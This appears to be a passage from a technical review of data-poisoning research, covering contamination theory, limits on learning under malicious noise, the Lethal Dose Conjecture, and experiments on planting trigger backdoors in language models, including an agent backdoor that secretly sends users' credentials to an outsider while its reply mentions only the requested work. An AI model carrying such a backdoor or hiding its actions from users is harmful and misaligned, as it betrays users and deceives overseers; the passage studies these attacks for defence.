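Halder and colleagues solve the problem exactly in a simple model with d separate weights to learn. Each example, clean or poisoned, involves only one weight, chosen at random, so each weight gets N/d examples on average. The labels of the poisoned examples are wrong by an amount proportional to the cap. The damage depends on whether d/N stays fixed while ε shrinks (scarce data) or d/N goes to zero first (ample data).

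With scarce data, most weights receive no poison at all. The few that do have little clean data to offset it, so each is wrong by an amount of order τ. The total damage is

K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ²,

where K and C are constants. The first term is the cost of capping clean examples and the second is the effect of the poison. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives a best cap proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

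With ample data, every weight receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and the poison shifts all of them by a small amount of order ετ. The damage is proportional to

(A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)²,

with A and B constant. The best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/q), and the damage to ε^(2−2/q).

The difference comes from the order of averaging and squaring. If 1% of the weights are wrong by 2 and the rest are right, the mean squared error is 0.04, whereas if all of them are wrong by 0.02, it is 0.0004. The total displacement is the same, but concentrating it on 1% of the weights makes the mean squared error a hundred times as large.

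| q | Exponent, scarce data | Exponent, ample data | Damage at ε = 0.01, scarce | Damage at ε = 0.01, ample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Very large | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The damage figures were calculated with all constants set to 1, so only their scaling with ε is reliable. For q = 4, cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of 32 when data is ample but by less than 5 when it is scarce. For q = 2, the ample-data exponent of 1 matches the square of the √ε error in the finite-variance case. In the last row, where extreme values hardly occur, scarcity alone still changes the scaling from ε² to ε. For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the ample-data exponent is instead the smaller of the two.

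A rough calculation shows where one regime gives way to the other. If all clean examples count equally and poison is a small minority on each weight, the damage from poison at a fixed cap is about

τ²ε²(1 + d/m).

When poisoned examples far outnumber weights, d/m is negligible and the damage scales as ε². When there are fewer poisoned examples than weights, the second term is the larger one. For example, with 1,000 weights and 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the damage is 11 times what the ample-data formula predicts, even though there are 100 examples per weight.

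This does not contradict the ε² of Chen and colleagues, which describes the best possible estimator for bell-curve data, whereas Halder and colleagues analyse one particular learner. That learner has an advantage because its cap is tuned to the true ε. Chen and colleagues point out in their general theory that nobody can estimate ε from the data without assumptions about the poison, so a developer would have to guess the cap.

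### The language-model runs

Halder and colleagues also pretrained language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text. The smallest was planned to train on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion. The poison was chat-like text in which a trigger preceded random gibberish or, in a second series, French. They poisoned a larger share of the data than most backdoor research does because they aimed to measure general damage.

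Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a non-integer power of ε. The exponent drifted during training and differed between models. When the poison was gibberish, the exponent was higher for larger models at the end of the planned training.

Heavy tails may not be the whole explanation. The poisoned and clean runs had the same total number of tokens, so a model with 5% poison also trained on 5% less clean text. This reduction alone should raise perplexity roughly in proportion to ε, and over a limited range the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε² can look like a single power of ε with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues consider linear terms, which they attribute mainly to models not at the minimum of the clean validation loss, but argue that such terms cannot account for the exponents of the larger models.

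In their own explanation, training time is the cap. Training quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply but takes far longer to learn the flat ones, so stopping after a finite time leaves the flattest directions unlearned. Longer training picks up more of the clean signal in those directions, but also more of the poison's influence.

The ε² result and the two exponents of the simplified model are proved, and simulations of that model agree with the predicted exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. Applying the results to language models requires assuming that the loss is approximately quadratic late in training, that the flat directions follow a power law, and that both the unlearned signal and the poison's influence spread across them in a similarly regular way. It also requires assuming that training happens to end near the time when the competing effects balance. Halder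 and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say that several of its assumptions still lack experimental support.

They tested one of them by measuring the curvature of the loss in a single model with 168 million parameters. The flat directions looked consistent with a power law, but the measurement was reliable only over about a 16-fold range of curvature.

It is also unclear whether a language model counts as having scarce or ample data. Halder and colleagues suggest that stronger models are further into the ample regime, because those models' curves look more stable at small ε. But the raw ratio of parameters to tokens is 1.6% for their smallest model and 3.2% for their largest, so by that measure the largest model has scarcer data. Their suggestion therefore depends on an "effective" number of parameters and examples, which they do not measure.

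Which law applies matters when extrapolating from an experiment with a lot of poison to an attack with very little. For q = 4, going from 1% poison to 0.001% would reduce the damage about 32,000-fold under the ample-data law but only 100-fold under the scarce-data law. In the simplified model, the scarce-data law eventually applies as ε shrinks, whatever the fixed ratio of weights to examples.

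## How many clean examples a task needs and how much poison it tolerates

The error that poison causes in an estimated average does not shrink as the dataset grows, and poison limits a classifier's accuracy in a similar way. An attacker who wants only one wrong answer can succeed with much less poison than one would expect from this limit. How much less seems to depend on how many clean examples a model needs to learn the task.

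### The limit on overall accuracy

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that sorts inputs into two classes. With probability ε, an attacker who knows the true rule gets to supply a training example of their own in place of a genuine one. Let α be the error rate that the learner has to stay below on each class. No learner can guarantee this for every rule and every distribution of inputs once

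ε ≥ α/(1 + α).

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1% poison.

To see why, suppose a spam filter has to learn one of two rules. Both count pill adverts as spam and family letters as legitimate. Rule A counts lottery messages as spam and loan offers as legitimate, and rule B does the reverse. Whichever of these two kinds is spam makes up 10% of the genuine spam, and the other makes up 10% of the genuine legitimate mail.

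If rule A is true, the attacker plants loan offers among the examples labelled spam and lottery messages among those labelled legitimate. Out of every 11 examples labelled spam, on average nine are then adverts for pills, one is a genuine lottery message and one is a planted loan offer. If rule B is true, the attacker does the reverse, and the mix is the same except that the loan offer is genuine and the lottery message is planted. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it can only guess which rule is true, however much data of this kind it has. A wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class.

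Below the limit, a good learner can keep the damage small. Kearns and Li show that if the number of possible rules is finite and the sample is large enough, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error below α whenever ε is less than α/4. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a learner can achieve an error of order ε for any class of rules learnable from clean data, even if the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt.

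But such a learner may have to search through every rule, which usually takes far too long. For fast learners that only have to handle one known distribution of inputs, it can matter a great deal whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct tasks in which a fast learner tolerates corruption in some share of examples picked at random, but fails at a hundredth of that share if the attacker picks them. They can construct such tasks for any smaller fraction too.

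The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the rules are. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that label every number above some cut-off "yes" and the rest "no" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can label a low number "yes" and a higher one "no". Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. From here on, d stands for the VC dimension, not a number of coordinates.

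*Sample efficient strategies* give the price of getting close to the limit. If the poison share is Δ below α/(1 + α), *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* proves that a learner needs on the order of

α/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and a 10% error rate, this comes to about 120 examples without poison, 300 at 5% poison, 1,800 at 8% and 130,000 at 9%. A small dataset therefore runs into trouble well before 9.1%.

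A dataset can also lack one of the two classes. Kearns and Li consider rules that depend only on how many of a list of yes/no features an input has. With 101 features and an allowed error rate of 10%, a learner that gets only positive examples tolerates less than 0.1% poison. Their fast algorithm that uses examples of both classes tolerates 1.25%.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Kearns and Li also describe a way to protect any learner that needs s clean examples. It trains a model on each of many separate batches of s examples and keeps the model that makes the fewest mistakes on further data. This tolerates a poison share of order (ln s)/s, which is 4.6% for s = 100. At that share only about one batch in 110 is free of poison, but one good model is enough, because it will be selected for its low error on the further data.

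The method needs a lot of data. If a clean batch gives a good model half the time, finding a good model with 95% confidence takes about 670 batches, or 67,000 examples. The method also fails against targeted attacks, because a model that is wrong about a single chosen input makes almost no extra mistakes on the test.

Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture is that, under a targeted attack, a training set of N examples tolerates at most on the order of N/n₀ poisoned ones, where n₀ is again the number of clean examples that the prediction needs. An attacker who inserts and removes about that many examples on average can make any learner's prediction no better than a label picked at random. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as a program that always answers "cat", because poisoning cannot change their predictions.

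Intuitively, the dataset can be split into N/n₀ groups of n₀ examples, each large enough to teach the prediction, and the attacker needs about one poisoned example per group. Once one example in n₀ is poisoned, most random groups of that size contain at least one poisoned example.

If n₀ = 100 and we ignore the unknown constant, a dataset of 1,000 examples tolerates about 10 poisoned examples and a dataset of 100,000 tolerates about 1,000, which is 1% in both cases. But if the larger dataset is used for a harder prediction with n₀ = 10,000, it tolerates only about 10 poisoned examples, or 0.01%. If n₀ is larger than N, the prediction is unreliable even without an attacker.

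### The argument from two distributions

The general argument for the conjecture compares two distributions, P and Q, for which the correct answers on the chosen input differ. Let V again be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. One can draw examples in pairs, one from P and one from Q, so that the two examples in each pair are identical with probability 1 − V.

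If a learner gets n clean examples, the chance that any of the n pairs differ is at most nV. When none differ, the learner has the same data under P as under Q, so it responds the same way. The probability that it gives a certain answer can therefore differ by at most nV between P and Q. For that probability to differ by τ, the learner needs at least τ/V clean examples. With V = 1% and τ = 50 percentage points, that is 50 examples.

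In the second step, the attacker takes N clean examples from P and replaces each with its partner from Q. Most partners are identical to the originals, so this changes only NV examples on average, or 10 out of 1,000 when V = 1%. The resulting data has exactly the same distribution as clean data from Q, so every learner responds as if Q were true. Learning therefore takes at least about 1/V clean examples, and corrupting a share V of the data is enough to mislead any learner.

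### Two tasks that fit the conjecture

In the task that Wang and colleagues call bijection uncovering, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups but doesn't know which label belongs to which group. They compare this to using a perfect pretrained feature extractor. It is like having photographs of 100 bird species sorted correctly into 100 piles and needing only the names.

The learner can be sure of a pile's name once it has seen a labelled example from that pile, or once all the other names have been assigned to other piles. After n random examples, the chance that none came from a given pile is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so n₀ is of order k. The attacker picks a second name that the learner would have given this pile with probability at most 1/k, and swaps the two names throughout the data. The swap changes 2N/k labels on average, or 20 of 1,000 labels when there are 100 species. By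 symmetry, the learner now gives the correct name with probability at most 1/k.

The other task is pure memorisation of M unrelated inputs, each with its own label, such as people's birthdays. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's, so the learner has to see an input to learn its label, which takes on the order of M examples. An attacker can leave the learner guessing by deleting every example of a chosen input, which takes N/M deletions on average. For M = 100, that is about 10 deletions from a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 from a dataset of 100,000. In this task N/n₀ is roughly the number of examples relevant to the chosen input, so the conjecture amounts to a claim about the local share.

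### Error rates under targeted poisoning

The conjecture concerns one prediction at a time. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) instead examines what fraction of test inputs are vulnerable. The attacker learns which input will be tested and then replaces up to εN training examples. The error rate is the probability that this attacker can force a mistake. Gao and colleagues had already shown that learning remains possible if ε shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for a fixed ε, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is of order dε if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly.

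d matters because of rare inputs. Suppose that d = 10 and the attacker can replace 5 of 1,000 examples, so ε = 0.5%. Take ten inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, one of them common and the other nine with a probability of 0.25% each. Each rare input appears in the training data two or three times on average, so the attacker can nearly always relabel every copy of the one that will be tested. The learner then can't infer that input's true label from the data, and averaged over the possible true labels, it is wrong at least half of the time. The nine rare inputs make up 2.25% of the tests, so the overall error rate is at least about 1%. With 5 replacements out of 100 examples, the rare inputs can each have a probability of 2.5%, and the same calculation gives about 11%.

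Often no rule fits the data perfectly, because the same input can have different labels. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lowest achievable excess error over the best rule in the class is then of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

They explain this with a coin. The learner sees N tosses and has to predict one more, whose outcome the attacker already knows. A fair coin tossed 10,000 times has about a 95% chance of landing heads between 4,900 and 5,100 times. By changing about 100 tosses, or 1%, the attacker can nearly always make the majority the opposite of the outcome to be predicted. A learner that predicts the majority is then wrong almost every time, while one that guesses at random is wrong half the time.

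The learner can limit the effect of poison by taking a majority vote over 100 randomly chosen tosses. On average only one of these is poisoned, while the number of heads typically varies by about five by chance, so the poison changes the result less than a tenth of the time, which is roughly √ε for ε = 1%. No learner can do much better. To predict well on clean data, a learner has to predict heads nearly always when the chance of heads is 60% and hardly ever when it is 40%. Its probability of predicting heads has to rise from near 0 to near 1 within those 20 percentage points, so somewhere in that range a shift of two points must change it by nearly a tenth, which the attacker can exploit.

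The next table gives both rates for d = 10 and 5 poisoned examples.

| N | Poison share ε | Some rule fits perfectly: dε | No rule fits perfectly: √(dε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With the same five poisoned examples, ten times as much data reduces the error tenfold when a perfect rule exists, but only about threefold when none does.

These figures show how the error scales and are not predictions. Hanneke and colleagues' explicit upper limit on the error is 42dε, which exceeds 100% at N = 1,000 and so guarantees nothing. It falls below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, only when N exceeds 4,200. Their general lower limit at N = 1,000 is 0.16%. Chornomaz and colleagues' upper and lower limits are similarly far apart, and at ε = 0.5% their explicit lower limit applies only to datasets of about 6,800 examples or more.

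With N clean examples, the best error a learner can guarantee is of order d/N if a perfect rule exists and √(d/N) otherwise. Replacing N with 1/ε gives the two rates under poisoning. So against a targeted attacker, a large dataset with a poison share of ε guarantees only about as much accuracy in the worst case as 1/ε clean examples. A thousand examples with five poisoned ones are equivalent to about 200 clean examples, and a hundred with five poisoned ones to about 20.

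This fits the conjecture. If a perfect rule exists and d = 10, a learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to reach a 10% error rate. A targeted attacker can prevent this with about 1% poison, while an attacker who only wants to lower overall accuracy has to corrupt up to 9.1% of the data.

### Where the conjecture overstates the attacker

The argument from two distributions shows that learning takes at least about 1/V examples, but this does not prove the conjecture, because learning sometimes takes many more. Suppose an input has the label "yes" in 51% of cases and "no" in 49%, or the reverse, and the learner has to work out which label is more common. Here V is 2%, so the argument gives a minimum of 45 examples, but identifying the more common label with 95% confidence takes about 6,800.

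With n₀ = 6,800, N/n₀ is about 150 for a dataset of a million examples. But about 510,000 of those examples have the more common label, so a simple majority vote stays correct until the attacker has changed about 10,000 of them. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, the gap between the two figures, measured as a ratio, is ten times wider. No single constant can cover all such tasks, so the conjecture can't be right for noisy labels in its general form. Wang and colleagues' treatment of classes that follow bell curves has the same gap, because they prove only a lower limit on n₀. N/n₀ is still a rough minimum for how many poisoned examples a good defence can tolerate, since a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data achieves it. In the memorisation and bijection tasks, where every input has one certain label, it is also a rough maximum.

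Even where the scaling is right, the constant factor is uncertain. In the memorisation task with M = 100, n₀ is about 100 if the required probability of a correct answer is 63%, but about 300 if it is 95%. For N = 1,000, N/n₀ is then 10 or about 3, although the attacker has to delete 10 examples either way. For real tasks, n₀ is usually unknown. It is defined for the best possible learner, so testing an actual learner gives only an upper bound.

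In the conjecture, the attacker can also remove examples, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do. This limit may not matter much for targeted attacks. In the memorisation task, instead of deleting ten true examples, an attacker could add ten with the same false label and leave the learner with a tie. An attacker can also make data from P and Q look the same by adding to each the examples that are more common in the other.

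Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the conjecture is too pessimistic about indiscriminate attackers who can only insert examples. They point to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. At 1% poison, a leading voting defence could not guarantee any correct predictions. Yet with 3% poison and no defence, the strongest indiscriminate attack known at the time lowered a neural network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%.

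Part of this difference comes from what the two figures measure. The guarantee is calculated for each test image as if the attacker had spent all the poison on it, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poison against every image. The attack result shows only what one known method achieved. But the theory does support the objection, because the best achievable error is of order ε against indiscriminate attacks and of order dε against targeted ones, and the conjecture was meant for targeted attacks.

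Indiscriminate attacks may still be harmful, because ordinary training can do much worse than the best possible learner. Suya and colleagues tested four attacks on linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points in telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 or a 6 from a 9, by about 9 points on pictures of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points on the Enron emails.

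They attribute the differences to how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies and how extreme the poisoned examples can be. They tested the last factor on the 1s and 7s by letting the attacker use pixel values outside the range possible in real images. Poisoning raised the error by 2.2 percentage points with the normal range, 3.1 with twice that range and 4.4 with three times that range.

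## The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor

When an attacker wants a model to give a wrong answer on an ordinary input, clean examples of similar inputs counteract the poisoned ones. Backdoors mostly avoid this problem because ordinary data rarely contains the trigger. In recent experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor barely changed when the clean data grew a hundredfold. Results from earlier work on image classifiers were less consistent.

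### Image classifiers at a fixed poison share

Researchers used to state an attacker's budget mainly as a percentage of the training set. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether that percentage is enough to compare attacks. They kept the poison share at 1% and varied the number of training images, so larger datasets contained more poisoned images. Each attack would have worked equally well at every size if the share alone determined success, and better on larger datasets if the count alone did. Dataset size had a large effect, but they found no consistent trend. The effect differed from attack to attack, and the success curves of two attacks crossed.

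Only two of their four main attacks were backdoors, while the other two each targeted a single test image. All four relied on small, carefully optimised changes to each poisoned image, and their success depended heavily on the details of training. One of the backdoors worked 69% of the time in a setup close to the original one, but as little as 18% of the time on a more widely used network. Because the attacks were so fragile, their irregular response to dataset size is weak evidence about how the share or number of poisoned examples affects attacks in general. It does show that experiments with the same percentage of poisoned data may not be comparable.

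*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) describes an attack that was particularly effective on smaller training sets, with the best results at 500 images. A fixed count would imply the opposite, because a given share of a smaller set contains fewer poisoned images. But this attack had no trigger. It pushed a classifier to put all images into one chosen class, so it had to overcome the clean examples of every other class.

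### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues designed their pretraining experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a computing budget. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

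The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. The text was noticeably damaged once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

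The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker was assumed to control 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The experiments tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the results place the requirement between 100 and 250. It could still differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. The results are consistent with slow growth as the dataset gets larger, but not with proportional growth, which would have multiplied the requirement by more than 20.

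Anthropic plots backdoor strength against the number of poisoned documents a model had read so far. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to strengthen after about 100 to 125 documents, and in the smallest after about 150 to 250. If anything, the larger models, which had more clean data, needed fewer poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor, although its share of poisoned data was the highest. Its perplexity increased by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others.

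However, larger models tend to learn more from each example, so model size could have hidden a dilution of the poison by clean text. The runs with half and double the standard amount of text test this by varying the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents with half, standard and double the text. This is direct evidence against dilution, but it covers a much narrower range of dataset sizes.

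In another series of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave it the backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poison share between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with different shares reached similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples, even though a run at 0.1% had by then used 50 times as much data as one at 5%. Somewhat more poisoned examples were needed when many were packed into the same training step.

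### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Pretraining datasets are never small, so the effect of having little data overall is easier to see in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 English questions and answers. They poisoned some examples by adding a trigger to the question and giving the answer in German. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

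On this evidence, a small dataset is no easier to backdoor than a large one if the attacker can insert a fixed number of examples, and it is harder if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data gets 10 examples into a dataset of 1,000, which is too few for this backdoor, but 1,000 examples into a dataset of 100,000, which is more than ten times as many as the attack needs.

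The measurement is fairly rough. The researchers ran most settings two or three times at the two smaller sizes and often only once at the largest. The number of poisoned examples needed could also have changed by almost a factor of two within the range of 50 to 90. OpenAI also doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service trains the model. Still, if the attack needed a fixed share of the training data, it would have required 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples at the largest size.

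They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which they fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. To summarise the results, they had a program search for a simple formula that fits the success rates. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 · N^(−0.86^m).

Each additional poisoned example makes the exponent 14% smaller, so N soon hardly matters. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for m gives

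m = ln(ln N / ln(0.86/0.8)) / ln(1/0.86).

N appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. The table compares this formula with the one fitted to the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/N)^(0.9^m), and with the counts measured for that backdoor.

| N | Llama, fitted count for 80% success | Share of N | GPT-3.5-turbo, fitted count | GPT-3.5-turbo, measured count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
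| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 32 | 50–90 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% | 35 | 50–90 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% | 37 | 50–90 |

According to the Llama formula, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. But the formulas don't reliably predict exact numbers. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula puts the requirement well below the measured range. The Llama formula can't predict a compliance rate above 86%, yet a Llama model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike within the range they tested, and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The fits therefore support a weak dependence on N, but not the specific double logarithm, and extrapolating them to a billion examples would be guesswork.

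Another limitation of the Llama experiment is that the poisoned fraction of the harmful requests stayed at 50% as the datasets grew. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are contrast examples, which are clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones, without the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. The rest of the data were harmless instructions, and only this part grew with the dataset. For instance, a dataset of 100,000 examples with 34 poisoned ones contained 34 refusals and 99,932 harmless instructions.

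This experiment therefore shows that the poisoned share of the whole dataset doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. It doesn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the harmful requests. Adding 10,000 refusals instead of 10,000 harmless instructions might have produced a different result.

The German backdoor is a better test of that possibility. Every clean example paired a question without the trigger with an English answer, so it was also a contrast example. The number of these examples grew about a hundredfold and the poisoned share of all questions fell from 5–9% to below 0.1%, but the number of poisoned examples needed stayed in the same range. Refusals may still dilute a backdoor against safety training more than English answers dilute one that changes the language, since the researchers used the matched design for harmful requests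 with GPT-3.5-turbo as well.

### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

The required number is sometimes larger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. Once the date it was given reached a chosen year, the agent added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider, and its reply mentioned only the requested work.

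One study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to find out how many poisoned conversations it takes to plant a backdoor. It varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked in at least 90% of test cases with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met this standard, even when they made up about 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

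They also grouped the runs by poison share.

| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Pallakonda and colleagues emphasise that success dips when the share of poisoned examples is between 35% and 45%, rather than rising steadily with the share. This is weak evidence, because success mostly does rise with the share in their table, and the difference between 22 out of 48 and 6 out of 17 could easily be chance. Shares and counts also tend to rise together in this sweep, since the amount of clean data varies only fourfold. The failures below 750 poisoned examples are more convincing. Two runs with a share between 15% and 25% installed the backdoor, while runs with nearly twice that share failed because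 they had too few poisoned examples.

The researchers trained on each dataset twice, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer updates. At 32 conversations per update, 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations give about 97 updates, while 3,181 of each give about 400. Short training can't fully explain the failures, because runs with few poisoned conversations also failed when paired with the largest clean set. But it is unclear from the sweep whether the model needed 750 different poisoned conversations or just about 1,500 exposures to poisoned conversations, which a smaller number repeated more often could have provided.

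Chance also had a large effect, even well above 750. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, differing only in the random seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, despite nearly identical training losses. The threshold is therefore better understood as a range over which success becomes likely. Pallakonda and colleagues did at most four runs per combination near the threshold and do not estimate the probability of success.

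The share of clean conversations did affect whether the agent's backdoor went off only with its trigger. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors went off on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when most conversations were poisoned.

The next table compares the language-model experiments. It gives pretraining data and shares in tokens, and the Llama counts come from the fitted formula.

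| Backdoor | Range of data | Poison count needed | Share at the smallest size | Share at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining | 6–260 billion training tokens | Between 100 and 250 | At most 0.007% | At most 0.00016% |
| Harmful answers, Llama | 1,000–100,000 training examples | 30–34 | 3% | 0.034% |
| German answers, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000–100,000 training examples | 50–90 | 5–9% | 0.05–0.09% |
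| Credential theft, 4-billion-parameter agent | 795–3,181 clean conversations | At least 750 | At least 49% | At least 19% |

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it varies widely between experiments. The experiments differ in model, behaviour, training method and standard for success, so the table does not show which backdoors are inherently harder to plant. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 when only the learning rate changed. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number stays nearly constant for even larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

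### Why clean data does not dilute a trigger

This is consistent with the theory of contamination, in which clean data limit how far poison can shift an estimate. For an input that contains the trigger, only clean examples with the same trigger could do this, and normally there are none. Poisoned examples then make up 100% of the examples with the trigger, whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000. Even the median breaks down once 50% of the data are poisoned.

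If a classifier labels each input by a majority vote of the 11 most similar training examples, six poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. This works when the similarity measure gives great weight to the trigger, because the poisoned examples are then the nearest neighbours of any input with the trigger and decide the vote regardless of how much clean data there is. If the measure ignores the trigger, nearly all the neighbours are clean and the six poisoned examples have no effect. A neural network has no fixed similarity measure but learns during training which features of the input matter, so the poisoned examples have to train it both to detect the trigger and to respond to it as the attacker intends.

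This suggests that the poison count resembles n₀, the number of clean examples needed to learn a task, except that the task is the attacker's. A minimum number of examples for learning the trigger can explain why 250 documents succeeded in pretraining and 100 failed, whereas the local share can't, because it was 100% in both cases. It would also explain why the count differs between behaviours and training methods but hardly depends on the amount of clean data. This is an interpretation, though, and none of the experiments measured how much data it takes to learn a trigger without any competing clean data.

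The argument depends on the trigger being absent from ordinary data. Suppose one clean document in 10,000 contains it. A dataset of a million clean documents then has 100 clean examples with the trigger, so adding 250 poisoned ones would make 71% of the examples with the trigger poisoned. In a dataset of 100 million, there are 10,000 clean examples with the trigger, and the same 250 would make up 2.4%. If the argument is right, the number of poisoned examples needed for such a trigger would grow with the dataset. The German and gibberish experiments used artificial triggers, and the clean conversations in the agent experiment never contained the chosen year, so these experiments don't test that prediction.

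The Lethal Dose Conjecture can be consistent with a constant count even though its limit, N/n₀, grows with the dataset, because that limit applies to the best possible defence and ordinary training is not one. If a developer split the data into 1,001 parts, trained a model on each and had the models vote, 250 poisoned examples could corrupt at most 250 votes, leaving 751 to outvote them. A single model trained on all the data lacks this protection.

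### Theories of what a backdoor costs

Two mathematical theories from 2026 describe more precisely what an attacker needs. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) ask how strong a trigger must be when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. A trigger's strength is how far it moves an input from its original position. In a picture, a stronger trigger would be a more visible mark.

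Their model has two classes of data, each following a bell curve in many dimensions. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The learner is a single artificial neuron that adds up a weighted sum of the inputs and, in one version, a squared term:

output = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + constant.

Here x is the input, w contains the ordinary weights, u is a direction that the neuron can use as a feature, and β determines how strongly the neuron responds to that feature.

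Without the squared term, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to εα. Adding the trigger to an input also moves it a distance α in that direction, so the push towards the wrong class is proportional to εα². To keep the push constant as ε falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to ε^(−1/2).

With the squared term, the neuron can become a detector for the trigger. The poison makes β proportional to εα², and an input with the trigger multiplies this by another α². The push is therefore proportional to εα⁴, so the required trigger strength grows only as ε^(−1/4). If the poison share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning but only 3.2 times as strong with it.

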